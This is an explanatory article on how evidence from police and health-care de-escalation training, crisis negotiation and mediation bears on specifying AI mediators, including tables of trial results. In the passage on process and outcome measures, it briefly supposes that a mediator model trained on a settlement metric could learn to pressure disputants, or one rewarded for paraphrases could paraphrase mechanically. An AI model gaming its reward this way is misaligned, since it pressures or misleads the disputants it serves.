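# What de-escalation research implies for specifying AI mediators in human disputes

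## De-escalation, crisis negotiation, mediation and the idea of a behaviour specification

An AI mediator is an AI system that acts as the neutral third party in a dispute between two or more people. The systems researchers have tried run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to read and write messages. An AI mediator therefore works mostly through what it writes to the disputants and when it writes it. Someone has to decide how it should behave, including whether it may propose terms, how it should answer an insult, and what it should do if one side seems afraid of the other.

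Three older practices offer guidance for specifying AI mediators. In de-escalation, police officers and nurses use words and actions to make a conflict less intense. Crisis negotiators, most of them police, talk with people who threaten to harm themselves or others. Mediators help disputants reach a settlement but cannot impose one. The three practices share many techniques, but they give the helper different roles, and a technique that works in one role may fail in another.

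### Where the helper stands

In 2018 a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto and then told a police officer, Constable Ken Lam, that he had a gun. Lam, himself a target of the threat, arrested him a few minutes later without using force. *Exploring the Relationship Between Officer Safety and De-escalation in a Simulated Crisis* (MacIsaac, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) opens with this case because opinion on it was divided. The public and the press mostly praised Lam, but some critics thought he had put bystanders at risk.

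The person de-escalating a conflict is often also a party to it. *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) collects definitions of de-escalation, one of which traces the whole process to conflicting goals, desires or needs between officer and citizen. Health-care staff can be parties too. *De-escalation of aggressive behaviour in healthcare settings* (Hallett and Dickens, 2017) lists compulsory detention and the invasion of an older patient's privacy during bathing among the events that lead up to de-escalation. The officer or nurse usually wants something from the other person and can fall back on force or restraint. An officer who steps between quarrelling neighbours is closer to a mediator, but still has the power to arrest.

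Crisis negotiators usually respond to someone else's emergency. Regini (2004), in *Crisis Intervention for Law Enforcement Negotiators*, describes crisis intervention as short-term psychological help for a person in temporary extreme emotion. Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano (2005), in *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation*, write that its main purpose is to restore that person's ability to cope. Some incidents also involve bargaining. The FBI distinguishes hostage-taking, in which someone holds people to get money, freedom or political change, from incidents in which a person acts out of anger or despair and has no clear demand.

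Royce's *The Negotiator and the Bomber* describes two approaches to crisis negotiation. The instrumental approach treats it as an exchange over demands between rational parties. The expressive approach focuses on emotion and the relationship with the negotiator, partly because a person in crisis may be in no state to bargain and the negotiator cannot postpone the talks. Later work combines the two and adds identity, or "face", meaning how each speaker needs to appear. Quarrels between flatmates or business partners also involve a mix of demands, emotions, relationships and identity.

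In either approach the negotiator talks mainly with one person and is not neutral. The man in Royce's case allegedly went into a country town in New South Wales with loaded weapons and a live bomb strapped to his body, and the negotiator's job was to help the police serve a warrant on him. But a negotiator can focus on one person's grievance and leave that person's account of events unchallenged, because nobody with a conflicting account has to accept what the negotiator says about it.

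Unlike an officer, a mediator cannot give orders, and owes both sides the same attention. The Singapore Convention, a United Nations treaty on international settlements reached through mediation, defines mediation as a process in which parties try to settle amicably with the help of a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". A United Nations lecture on the treaty stresses that this third party is impartial, and contrasts mediation with arbitration, where the third party decides the outcome.

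Suppose Marta and Joel, who used to share a flat, have lost £600 of their deposit over a ruined carpet, and each blames the other. If the mediator writes to Marta, "You did all the cleaning yourself", this would show her that the mediator has listened, but Joel, reading the same sentence, may well take it as a finding against him. Human mediators can reduce this problem by meeting the disputants separately, though they must then deal fairly with what each tells them in confidence.

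### Results and techniques

According to Hallett and Dickens, scholars writing about violence first used the word "de-escalation" mainly for military withdrawal and nuclear arms talks. The term had entered police training on domestic violence by the late 1970s, and it entered health care in the mid-1980s. Policing still has no agreed definition of it.

Engel and Cherkauskas compare a dozen definitions of de-escalation and find that they differ mainly in whether they describe a result or a set of techniques. Some police officers, for instance, have defined it by its result, as bringing a situation or a person in crisis back to calm with the least possible force. The US Department of Homeland Security's definition instead refers to communication and other techniques that stabilise or slow a potentially violent situation. Some police departments, including those of Austin and Louisville, now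 include both in their rules. Hallett and Dickens also include both in their definition for health care, which covers five things that staff do (communication, self-regulation, assessment, actions and keeping people safe) and three aims (reducing aggression, improving relations with the patient and using as little coercion as possible).

An officer who listens patiently for twenty minutes to a man who attacks anyway has de-escalated if "de-escalation" refers to techniques, but not if it refers to a result. Defining it as techniques is more useful for writing instructions, because a helper can choose words and actions but not their effect.

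Some parts of these definitions should not carry over to mediation. One in Engel and Cherkauskas's collection allows for "reasonable and necessary physical force", and another, from the police in Tempe, Arizona, refers to techniques for gaining compliance, which is not a mediator's aim. The health-care definition aims to reduce a patient's aggression "irrespective of its cause", which makes sense on a hospital ward at night. But disputants come to mediation to discuss the cause, so a mediator who calmed Marta and Joel without addressing the carpet would have done half the job at best.

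MacIsaac and colleagues further divide techniques into relational ones, such as listening, empathy and building rapport, and tactical ones, such as planning ahead, keeping control of oneself and acting decisively. Relational techniques are meant to calm the person through a bond with them. Tactical techniques are meant to end the incident quickly with the least risk of harm, and can include weapons. One of the examples is "red dot compliance", in which a patient changes behaviour on seeing the laser sight of a stun weapon.

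Writers define the scope of de-escalation differently. MacIsaac and colleagues discuss distance and cover (putting something solid between oneself and a weapon) under officer safety. Zaiser (2025), in *Hooks and triggers are an ill-informed shortcut in de-escalation and crisis intervention*, counts both as tactical de-escalation, along with gaining time.

Nearly all the de-escalation techniques an AI mediator could borrow are relational, because it has no body to shield and should have no weapon. Time and distance still have rough equivalents in text. A mediator that relays messages between two people can suggest a break, slow the exchange down, or talk to each person separately for a while. MacIsaac and colleagues also mention moving a person in crisis somewhere quiet, away from bystanders, and a private conversation does something similar.

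### Active listening

Active listening, which means showing a person that one has heard them, is the relational technique that trainers teach most explicitly. Royce reports that crisis negotiators generally define it as seeing a situation from the other person's perspective and letting the person know it. An often-quoted list from a 1997 article in the FBI's *Law Enforcement Bulletin* has seven skills. *The Aspirin of Crisis Negotiation*, by Poorboy and Quinby, adds an eighth, the summary. The examples below imagine a helper talking with Marta alone.

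| Skill | What the helper does | Marta's remark | The helper's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal encouragement | Gives a brief sign of attention | "I came home and the carpet was ruined." | "I see. And then?" |
| Open-ended question | Invites a story instead of a yes or no, and avoids "why", which can sound like interrogation | "He never even told me." | "Tell me how you found out." |
| Mirroring, or reflecting | Repeats the last words or the main idea | "I'm finished with covering for him." | "Covering for him?" |
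| Emotional labelling | Names the feeling the person seems to have | "Three weeks, and not one reply." | "You sound hurt." |
| Paraphrase | Puts the meaning into different words | "I scrubbed for two days and he gets half?" | "An even split would ignore the work you put in." |
| "I" message | States the helper's own reaction | "You're useless. You're on his side." | "I feel frustrated when I'm trying to help and hear that." |
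| Effective pause | Stays silent so that the person goes on | "Maybe I should have checked." | (Several seconds of silence.) |
| Summary | Restates content and feeling together | "So it's the money, and the cleaning, and him just vanishing." | "It sounds like you want the money settled, and his silence made you angrier still." |

Writers disagree about the purpose of listening. Royce cites one account in which the listener tries to understand the speaker without seeking agreement or trying to change them. Crisis negotiators do want to change what the person does next, and in the FBI's stairway model listening is the first step towards that influence. Mediators fall somewhere between the two, because they want the parties to move towards a settlement but should not decide which one.

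The list also makes the skill look more mechanical than good practitioners think it is. Zaiser asks for curiosity about the other person beyond a "formulaic exercising of a list", and warns that listening tactics may not seem authentic without real intention behind them. This warning is quite relevant to a language model, which could produce all eight kinds of response on demand.

### Facilitative and evaluative mediation

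Mediators differ over how far to go into the merits of a dispute. A facilitative mediator helps the disputants find their own terms, chiefly by asking questions and keeping the discussion orderly. An evaluative mediator assesses the case or proposes terms. In a dispute over a shared loss, a facilitative mediator might ask one disputant what a fair split would have to take into account, while an evaluative mediator might tell both disputants that a court would probably divide the loss equally.

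The two labels are imprecise. A contributor to Indisputably, a blog on dispute resolution, divides the second, "evaluation", into at least four acts: analysing the strengths and weaknesses of a case, predicting what a court would do, suggesting possible ways to resolve an issue, and recommending a particular settlement. The contributor suspects that many people are really bothered by pressure on the parties, which they assume accompanies these acts.

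A mediator can list three ways to divide 600 pounds and leave the choice to the parties, while a mediator who never comments on the merits can still push hard by telling two tired people that they must finish tonight. For an AI mediator, this breakdown is more useful than the labels. An instruction to "be facilitative" doesn't specify which of the four acts a model may perform, whereas a rule can allow suggestions, forbid predictions about courts and deal with pressure separately.

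### What a behaviour specification fixes

A behaviour specification is a written statement of what an AI system should and should not do, which developers use to train and test the system. AI companies publish such documents for their general-purpose models, and professional bodies publish standards of conduct for human mediators. A specification can set out results to aim at, behaviours to show and limits not to cross. For Marta and Joel's mediator, a result might be that both understand and freely accept any agreement they reach. A behaviour might be to summarise each side's account and ask whether the summary is right before anyone discusses terms. A limit might be never to pass on what one of them said in confidence.

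Police rules on force contain aims, limits and behaviours. Engel and Cherkauskas describe principles that the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, issued in 2016. These affirm the sanctity of human life, which is an aim, and prohibit shooting at moving vehicles, which is a limit. A model policy from national police organisations adds a behaviour: after giving a command, officers should allow the person reasonable time to respond before using force, provided the pause does not endanger anyone or let a suspect escape. Behaviours usually need conditions like this, and someone has to judge on the spot whether they hold. An AI mediator has to make that judgement itself, so its specification has to explain what the behaviour is for as well as name it.

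Leaving out any of the three causes trouble. A system whose only instruction is to reach agreement has a reason to pressure whichever disputant gives way more easily. If the specification lists only behaviours, the mediator can paraphrase both sides faithfully without making any progress. Limits hold even when breaking them would help. If Marta has privately said that she would settle for 200 pounds, the mediator must not tell Joel, even though doing so might end the dispute quickly. But a mediator given only limits could satisfy them all by staying silent.

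### Process measures and outcome measures

The evidence divides in the same way, into process measures and outcome measures. A process measure records whether the helper showed the taught behaviour, for example whether an officer used the listening skills from a course. An outcome measure records whether the behaviour had its intended result, such as less force or fewer injuries. Engel and Cherkauskas's table of police training evaluations has one column for the use of skills and others for force and for injuries to officers and members of the public. They regard less frequent and less severe force as the most important outcome. Many evaluations instead measure what trainees know, believe or feel confident about after a course, which is weaker evidence than either because a confident officer may behave exactly as before.

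Measuring a helper's behaviour is no substitute for measuring the outcome, or vice versa. A helper can do everything they were trained to do and still fail, because the outcome also depends on the other person. An encounter can also end well even if the technique didn't help. Zaiser makes this point about "hooks and triggers", a popular method in which first responders look for topics that a person likes to talk about and avoid those that upset them. When an encounter ends calmly, responders may credit the method and overlook other causes, such as the passage of time. To find out whether a behaviour produces a result, a study has to measure both and compare similar cases with and without the behaviour.

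The choice of measure can also shape how an AI mediator behaves, because developers can train the model to score well on it. A model rewarded for each paraphrase will paraphrase more, whether or not anyone feels heard. One rewarded for settlements may learn to push the parties to settle.

Settlement is also less clearly good than the absence of injury. In a count of agreements, one that Joel accepted out of exhaustion is worth the same as one that both sides think fair, and every impasse, meaning a dispute that ends without agreement, is a failure. Yet an impasse is sometimes the right ending, for instance when the only offer is much worse than what a small-claims court would probably award.

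## Controlled evaluations of de-escalation training in health care and policing

Most evaluations of de-escalation training come from health care. Engel, McManus and Herold (2020), in *Does De‐Escalation Training Work?*, searched across all professions and found 64 evaluations from a forty-year period, mainly in nursing and psychiatry and none with police officers. They found little sign that the training does harm and some evidence that it brings slight to moderate improvements. But they considered almost all the research designs questionable, so they could conclude little about whether the training works.

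De-escalation training is hard to test fairly. Suppose a ward records fewer assaults in the six months after a course than in the six months before. The course may have helped, but the ward may also have discharged two violent patients or hired more staff. A second, untrained ward would show what happened over the same months without the course. A randomised trial also assigns the training by lot, so that the keenest wards cannot volunteer for it.

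### Wards and nursing homes

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has twice looked for randomised trials of de-escalation. Du and colleagues (2017) found none that they could include on people whose aggression or agitation came from psychosis. Spencer, Johnson and Smith (2018) covered aggression with other causes and found one trial, with 306 older people with dementia in 16 French nursing homes. It measured changes in the residents' behaviour after staff training, and the reviewers remained uncertain whether de-escalation works.

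The best-known ward trial, Safewards, tested a broader programme than de-escalation training. Bowers and colleagues (2015) randomised 31 psychiatric wards in 15 English hospitals. Some wards adopted ten changes to daily practice, while the others got a programme for the staff's own physical health, so both groups had something new to do. Relative to the comparison wards, conflict, which included aggression and self-harm, fell by 15%, and containment, such as restraint and seclusion, fell by 26%. Only one of the ten changes was guidance on talking an agitated patient down. Others included softening bad news and helping patients and staff get to know each other. The trial is decent evidence that a ward can become calmer, but it can't show how much the talking down contributed.

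Some researchers rate the process of de-escalation itself. Observers using the De-escalating Aggressive Behaviour Scale, which Nau and colleagues published in 2009, score a nurse on seven items: whether the nurse values the patient, reduces fear, asks about the patient's worries, gives guidance, works out possible agreements, stays calm and avoids taking risks. All seven concern one helper and one patient, so rating a mediator would require additional items on how the mediator treats two people who disagree.

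### Eight police studies

Controlled studies of police training are recent. Engel and Cherkauskas searched for studies that measured what officers did in the field and used either a randomised design or a reasonable substitute, and found eight, the oldest from 2020. The table draws mostly on their review. A quasi-experiment here means a comparison in which training was not randomly assigned.

| City | Course and length | Design | Officers | Use of force | Injuries |
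|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | ICAT, 16 hours | Randomised, stepped-wedge | 1,049 | 28% lower | Public 26% lower, officers 36% lower |
| Indianapolis | ICAT, cut to 8 hours | Randomised, stepped-wedge | 1,563 | 20% lower | Public 25% lower, officers unchanged |
| Camden | ICAT, length not given | Quasi-experiment | 432 | 40% lower | Not measured |
| Cincinnati | Local course adapted from ICAT, 12 hours | Quasi-experiment | 893 | No change | No change |
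| Tempe | Local course (PATROL), 10 hours | Randomised | 109 trained, 107 untrained | No overall change | Public 58% lower, officers unchanged |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics and Trust, 13 to 27 hours | Randomised | 451 | No change | Not measured |
| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence, 11 hours | Randomised | 294 | No change | Not measured |
| Chicago | Situational Decision-Making, 16 hours | Randomised | 2,070 | 23% lower | Officers 48% lower, public not measured |

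Recorded use of force fell in four cities and showed no overall change in the other studies. No study found an increase in force or injuries, although critics of de-escalation had warned that it would put officers at risk.

### Louisville and Indianapolis

Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) trains police officers for encounters with people who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. Officers learn a decision-making model and how to recognise and respond to a crisis, communicate, and keep themselves safe.

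A police department usually wants all its officers to take such a course, so no permanent untrained group is left for comparison. Robin Engel, who led the Louisville evaluation, said in an interview with the Police Executive Research Forum, which developed ICAT, that researchers can still control when officers are trained. Engel also wanted to avoid mixing trained and untrained officers on the same patrols, because partners influence each other, so the team randomised whole divisions.

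In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts untrained, takes the course in an order set by lottery, and counts as trained from then on. CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training* describes one in Louisville, where researchers sorted nine patrol divisions into three groups and followed them from January 2018 to April 2020. After the first group took the course, they could compare it with two untrained groups, and after the second, they could compare two trained groups with one untrained group. A citywide event such as the arrival of a new police chief affects all three groups in the same month, so researchers comparing the groups would not mistake it for an effect of the course. After the third group took the course, no untrained group remained, so estimates of later effects depend more heavily on the statistical model.

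*Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020) reported the Louisville findings, and hundreds of American agencies have since adopted ICAT. Nobody repeated the trial until Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025) followed six police districts in Indianapolis for *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*. The Indianapolis department was short of money and officers, so it cut the course to eight hours and dropped the practice scenarios.

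The Indianapolis team counted the people on whom officers used force, district by district and month by month. Their model, in simplified form, is:

log(expected count) = β₀ + β₁T + district effect + time effect

T is 0 before a district's training and 1 afterwards. The district effect accounts for lasting differences in force between districts, and the time effect accounts for citywide changes. The coefficient β₁ measures the change when a district went from untrained to trained, and its estimate was −0.218. Because the model uses logarithms, the effect is e to the power of −0.218, or 0.804, which means 19.6% fewer people had force used on them. With six more months of data, the reduction was 18.3%.

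Arrests also fell by 15.3% after the training, which complicates this result because officers are more likely to use force when making an arrest than when giving directions. If something other than the training reduced arrests, the training accounts only for the drop in force beyond what fewer arrests would produce. Engel and colleagues estimate that drop at 5.0%, which is roughly the fall in force per arrest (0.804 / 0.847 ≈ 0.95). If the training itself taught officers to settle more encounters without an arrest, it accounts for the full 19.6%. Engel and colleagues therefore give a range of 5.0% to 19.6% for the training's own effect, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

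The fall was also uneven across districts. All six averaged less force after training, but nearly half of the combined drop in those averages came from the Northeast district, where the average fell from 41.2 people a month to 28.3. Although a thousand or more officers took part, the lottery only decided the order in which the six districts received training, and with so few districts, one unusual district can strongly affect the result.

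Right after the training, 69% of officers called it useful, but only 54% did four months later. Their attitudes to the public and to the use of force drifted back towards their starting point, although their attitudes to people in crisis remained better than before. Only about a third of officers answered the later survey. Still, the reduction in force lasted for eighteen months while much of the change in attitude did not, which is a good reason to be wary of evaluations that rely only on questionnaires.

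### Camden and Cincinnati

The largest estimated fall in serious force was 40%, in Camden, New Jersey, but the study had one of the weaker designs. Goh (2021) used synthetic control to compared Camden's police department with other large departments in the state. In this method, the researcher builds an artificial comparison city from a weighted mix of real ones, choosing the weights so that the mix matches the real city's record before the training. The gap between the two after the training is the estimated effect. But when Goh compared individual officers, the course had no significant effect on serious force. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, warns that limitations of the design may have inflated the 40% estimate. Camden was also unusual because the city had dissolved its old police department and built a new one.

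Cincinnati wrote its own course, modeled on ICAT, and taught it in three four-hour sessions over a year. The National Policing Institute's *Building the Evidence Base on De-escalation Training for Law Enforcement* describes an interrupted time series analysis, which tests whether the trend in force changed when each phase of training began. Neither force nor injuries changed. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that the long gaps between sessions may have diluted the training, but this is a guess they made after seeing the results. Chicago also taught its course in several sessions weeks apart, and force fell there.

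### Tempe

The police in Tempe, Arizona, developed a course around planning, assessment, time, moving to a better position, calling on other resources, and communication. It also taught officers to notice their own feelings and limits and to recognize when to walk away. A lottery assigned squads to the course or to a control group. *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training* (White, 2024) reports 109 trained officers and 107 controls.

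Orosco, White and Watts (2025), in *Can De-escalation Training Reduce Use of Force and Injuries to Citizens*, report that trained officers used force about as often as other officers, but used fewer strikes and other types of force likely to cause injury. They also report more time on the scene and fewer injuries to members of the public. A count of force incidents alone would not have shown these differences.

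The team also looked at encounters in which nobody used force. *Beyond force and injuries* draws on phone interviews with 282 residents who had recently dealt with an officer in the trial, and on body-camera footage of 476 encounters. Residents rated the trained officers higher for professionalism, fairness and honesty. This is one of the more useful policing findings for anyone designing a mediator, because it comes from residents who dealt with the officers and concerns ordinary conversations.

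### Better talk, the same amount of force

Polis Solutions, a training company, supplied the courses in the remaining two trials that found no change in use of force. The first took place in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona. According to *Randomized controlled trial of social interaction police training*, officers who took the course gave more priority to fair communication when considering a hypothetical encounter. The departments' force reports showed no evidence that the officers behaved differently at work. The training may have changed officers' survey answers but not how they talked to people, or it may have changed how they talked without affecting their use of force.

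*Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Virginia Beach that measured both how officers talked and how often they used force, so it could distinguish effects on one from effects on the other. A lottery assigned half of the department's officers to the course and the other half to a waiting list for the following year. The lead trainer wanted to teach communication in small steps, the way instructors teach shooting.

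The researchers then watched hundreds of hours of body-camera footage and coded what the officers did. According to City Journal's *Police De-Escalation Training* (2026), the footage came from domestic-violence calls and calls about intoxicated people. Both kinds of call are good tests of verbal de-escalation because the people involved are often upset or hard to reason with. A domestic call may also put an officer between two people who blame each other.

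The course did change how officers spoke. Trained officers were more likely to try to start a conversation and less likely to repeat a command. When they started one, they followed the trainers' advice to connect over things like hobbies and relationships. Coders also rated them as slightly more empathetic, although that difference was of borderline statistical significance. The changes were not large, and City Journal describes them as marginal.

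Use of force did not fall, and the trend was the same for officers who had taken the course and those still waiting for it. McLean and colleagues conclude that de-escalation training mostly improves the behaviours it targets, but that these behaviours are less strongly linked to force than the theory behind the training assumes. They recommend using the training to improve officers' interpersonal skills and using other methods to reduce force.

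The result fits an earlier one from Halifax, Canada, where researchers scored recordings of police officers in simulated encounters before and after a course called Verbal Judo. The officers improved on 4 of 15 behaviours, and their use of force in the simulations did not change. The study had no control group, so it adds only a little evidence.

The Virginia Beach trial matters for AI mediators because developers can most easily check whether a language model produces the right kind of sentence. They could count paraphrases and open questions in thousands of transcripts within an hour. The randomised trial shows that trained people can improve on such measures in real encounters without changing the outcome people care about most. It doesn't show that listening is useless, since a driver whom an officer treats politely has gained something even if the officer would never have used force.

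The result is limited because the researchers coded two kinds of call, while the force reports covered officers' work in general. The changes in speech were also small, and larger ones might have had more effect. Nix, one of the trial's researchers, points out in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that force depends on the threat, the other person's behaviour, department policy and the type of call. He compares communication skills to a satellite navigation system, which gives a driver better directions but does not shorten the distance.

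### Chicago

Dube, MacArthur and Shah's trial in Chicago tested a course in a different kind of skill. The course, which came out of the University of Chicago Crime Lab, deals with what officers think before they speak. It teaches them to notice when stress is affecting them, to distrust first impressions, and to consider other explanations of what they see. A man at a bus stop who reaches quickly into his jacket might have a gun, but he might also want to show his identity card or silence his phone. An officer who has thought of all three possibilities can act in a way that leaves time to find out which is right.

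Officers attended four four-hour sessions, several weeks apart, and spent the last two entirely on practice scenarios. In the field, trained officers used force 23% less, and racial disparities in arrests narrowed. The 48% drop in officer injuries is a rougher measure because it counts days off for any on-duty injury, including those unrelated to force.

In Virginia Beach, researchers saw officers use what they had learned but found no effect on force. The Chicago researchers found less force and better performance in simulators, but did not measure whether officers used the new way of thinking on the street. The two trials support the idea that how officers interpret a situation matters more than how they talk, but they did not test it, because the courses also differed in length and amount of practice, and the departments differed in most respects. A direct test would assign officers in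 one department to one course or the other. Even that would not show whether a machine would benefit from the same lesson.

### What the pooled evidence adds

In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) at the American Institutes for Research reviewed reforms meant to reduce police use of force or complaints. They screened 4,510 records and combined the results of 18 studies into one estimate. Officers subject to a reform used force 11% less on average than comparison officers, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% less to 5% more. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant.

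Ten of the 18 studies in this analysis concern body-worn cameras and five concern training. Only three of those five test de-escalation courses, in Louisville, Tempe and Camden, so the analysis does not provide a single number for whether de-escalation training works. For the five training studies, the researchers pooled force and complaints into one estimate, a fall of about 5%, with an interval from a 27% fall to a 23% rise. That range is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. The analysis covers data up to 2021 and does not include the newer trials in Chicago, Indianapolis and Virginia Beach.

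Jefferys and colleagues also estimated that results would range across new studies from 35% less force to 22% more. A department that adopts a reform can therefore expect a modest improvement on average, but may well see none.

### Why the results differ

Because police rarely use force, small trials can easily miss a real effect. In Indianapolis, a department of about 1,560 officers used force on about 145 people a month, or slightly more than one person per officer per year. At that rate, a group of 109 officers, as in Tempe, would produce about 120 cases in a year. If training cut force by 20%, the trained group would have about 96. A simple calculation that treats each case as independent suggests that a trial of this size would detect the difference less than half the time. With 300 officers in each group, the chance rises to about three in four, but it falls to about one in two if officers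 use force half as often. The lack of a significant change in Tempe is therefore weak evidence against the course. The same result is somewhat stronger evidence in Virginia Beach, where the two groups' trends looked the same, but that study could still have missed a small benefit.

Rarity can't explain why talk improved without any sign of less force, and the Virginia Beach researchers suggest looking at arrests. In a passage that City Journal quotes, they argue that research has linked some training to "increased use of alternatives to arrest, and fewer uses of force", but has not yet linked the targeted ways of talking to less force. On this account, training works when it changes what officers decide to do, since someone who isn't under arrest has less reason to fight. The Indianapolis results fit this explanation because arrests and force fell together, although crime was falling too.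 If the explanation is right, part of the benefit in policing has no direct counterpart in mediation, because a mediator has no power of arrest. The nearest equivalent might be deciding not to press the disputants to settle right away.

The courses also differ. ICAT has the best record, with less force in all three cities that used it under that name. Neither Polis course reduced force, and nor did the Cincinnati course, even though it was modelled on ICAT. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Effective Is Police De-Escalation Training?*, the criminologist Seth Watts, who worked on the Tempe trial, contrasts ICAT's focus on decisions and crises with the Tempe course's focus on how officers manage themselves.

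But the studies of different curricula also differed in who ran them and how they assigned officers to training. Engel and Nicholas Corsaro worked on both the Louisville and the Indianapolis trials, which trained whole areas of a city at a time. Kyle McLean led both trials of the Polis courses. In Virginia Beach the lottery picked officers from across the department, so trained and untrained officers could work side by side and learn from each other. That would shrink the difference between the groups even if the course worked. Mixing the groups might also make the course less effective, because officers in Indianapolis who felt that their peers and supervisors supported the training reported using its skills more often. Eight studies are not enough to tell whether ICAT is a better course or training a whole district at once is a better way to deliver one.

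Willingness to take part is a less convincing explanation, although volunteers could plausibly learn more. Jefferys and colleagues found that force and complaints fell by 31% in studies where officers volunteered and by a non-significant 8% where participation was mandatory, but the two estimates did not differ significantly from each other. The 31% figure also comes from only two trials, both of body-worn cameras, so it is not direct evidence about training people to listen.

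Solomon, a psychologist also quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's article, notes that causes other than training may explain changes in officers' behaviour. A department that introduces de-escalation training may also face lawsuits, federal oversight and dismissals, any of which can make officers more careful. This problem is most serious for before-and-after comparisons. Randomising the order in which districts receive training protects against citywide pressures, but not against an event that affects only one trained district.

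The field is also small enough that researchers often evaluate their own work. Engel took part in three of the eight studies that Engel and Cherkauskas assess, and Cherkauskas took part in two. Dube and colleagues tested a course that they had created. Isaza (2026), in *De-escalation Training*, calls ICAT the only programme to reduce force significantly in two separate, independent evaluations, but Isaza worked on the first of these, and Engel and Corsaro worked on both. These overlaps don't make the results wrong, and Engel's team reported no benefit in Cincinnati and no reduction in officer injuries in Indianapolis, findings that researchers determined to promote a product might have left out. Still, a replication by a team with no earlier stake in ICAT would be stronger evidence than another by the same researchers.

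### Which behaviour does the work

All eight studies test whole courses. An ICAT officer learns about decision-making, crises, communication, suicidal people who try to provoke the police into shooting them, safety tactics and when to step in with a colleague. If force then falls by a fifth, any of these parts, or several together, might be the cause. The cause might even be something outside the course. In Indianapolis, for example, the department's force reports began to include prompts about de-escalation, which can remind officers what their superiors expect.

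Comparing cities does not show which components of the training matter. Isaza advises departments to avoid any course without realistic practice, and most trainers would agree. Yet Indianapolis removed the practice scenarios and still recorded a large fall in the use of force. Practice may be unnecessary, or officers there may have already practised enough in other courses, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Isaza acknowledges that researchers do not know which components fail, and adds that a course may have worked even where force did not fall.

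Records of individual encounters are no easier to interpret. Engel and Cherkauskas describe more than 1,300 force reports from Oklahoma City, in which supervisors noted some form of de-escalation in nearly 90% of incidents. This figure doesn't show how often de-escalation fails, because the department files these reports only when an officer has used force, so the encounters that ended peacefully are missing. Even complete records would probably make de-escalation look less effective than it is, because officers are likely to try hardest to de-escalate with the most dangerous people.

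The outcomes measured in these eight studies also limit what designers of an AI mediator can borrow from them. The studies measured force, injuries and sometimes the public's opinion of an officer. None measured whether two people in a dispute reached terms both could accept, so a behaviour's effect on force may not predict whether it helps disputants.

To isolate the effect of a single behaviour, such as emotional labelling, researchers would have to compare a group taught the full course with a group taught the same course without that behaviour. This takes a great many officers when the outcome is as rare as the use of force. The trial in Fayetteville and Tucson came closest, since its groups received different amounts of training, but officers with more hours received more of every part of the course.

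## Recordings and simulations of crisis negotiation

The police trials compared whole courses, so they can't show how a particular question or sentence affects the person who hears it. Research on crisis negotiation comes closer, because recordings of real incidents preserve what the negotiator said and how the person in crisis replied, and simulations let researchers choose the negotiator's words. An AI mediator also works one message at a time, but most of the people in these studies were threatening suicide, or imagining that they were, and had no opponent in the conversation.

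### The stairway model

Much of this research responds to the stairway model, which Glavina Jelaš, Filipović and Pranjić (2024) credit to experienced FBI negotiators. In the version that Poorboy and Quinby describe, the negotiator and the person in crisis climb five steps:

1. Active listening. The negotiator paraphrases, asks open questions and names feelings, hoping to lower the person's distress and make clearer thinking possible.
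2. Empathy. The negotiator comes to understand the person's situation, feelings and motives.
3. Rapport. The two begin to trust and like each other, and the person says more.
4. Influence. The person becomes willing to accept the negotiator's suggestions.
5. Behavioural change. The person acts on one of them, for instance by releasing a hostage.

A later version, for use with people who are considering or attempting suicide, makes trust a separate step between rapport and influence. *Accelerating influence* (Van der Klok, Oostinga and colleagues, 2024), an article for the British security research centre CREST, quotes Vecchi and others (2019), who wrote that behaviour changes "only if the previous four stages have been successfully completed".

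This is a much stronger claim than that a good relationship helps. A relationship could make people more likely to cooperate without being necessary, and the steps could all matter even if their order didn't. If the strict claim held for disputes, a mediator would have to take both disputants through every step before either would change position on anything, and one who never warmed to the mediator would hold up the other indefinitely.

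The model grew mostly out of practice. Wells, an experienced crisis negotiator, writes that negotiators traditionally developed their tactics from tacit knowledge, which made the tactics hard to teach or test. *Effective police negotiation* (Grubb, 2023) traces many of the principles to other fields, including psychotherapy, nursing and marketing. According to Archer, British police training uses fixed models such as the stairway without explaining the theory behind them, and Archer and Todd add that the field has made little use of research on language. In *How do you get someone in crisis to choose life?* (2023), a conversation between researchers and police trainers published in The Psychologist, the former London negotiator Chula Rupasinha praises the national course but remembers wondering, "where was the psychology?"

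The success rates that supporters of the Behavioral Change Stairway Model can cite don't test the model itself. Poorboy and Quinby cite a figure of 95% for critical incidents that negotiators resolved without injury or death, whereas 78% of police assaults in hostage situations led to injury or death. But police tend to storm a building when talks are failing or someone is about to die, so those incidents were probably more dangerous from the start. The 95% also reflects everything else that happens while negotiators are talking, such as a person sobering up or getting tired.

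### How much negotiators listen

If listening is the first step, successful negotiators should do a lot of it, and they believe they do. In a 2021 survey by Poorboy, every negotiator who answered rated active listening as very or extremely important, and 96% said they used it "always" or "very often". But Webster, cited by Poorboy and Quinby, studied tapes of Canadian incidents and found active listening only about 13% of the time, or 6% excluding minimal encouragers such as "uh-huh". The negotiators confronted, suggested and advised much more often.

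This gap may reflect a failure of training, but nobody has established how much listening is enough. One good paraphrase in every ten remarks might achieve everything that paraphrasing can. The gap does show that negotiators' own accounts are a poor guide to what they say, which matters because so much of the literature consists of surveys and interviews.

Role-plays allow a closer look at negotiators' skill, but not at results. FBI agents used more emotional labelling and paraphrasing in practice scenarios after the bureau's negotiation course than before it. In another study, 25 expert negotiators used more active listening than 25 agents without the training.

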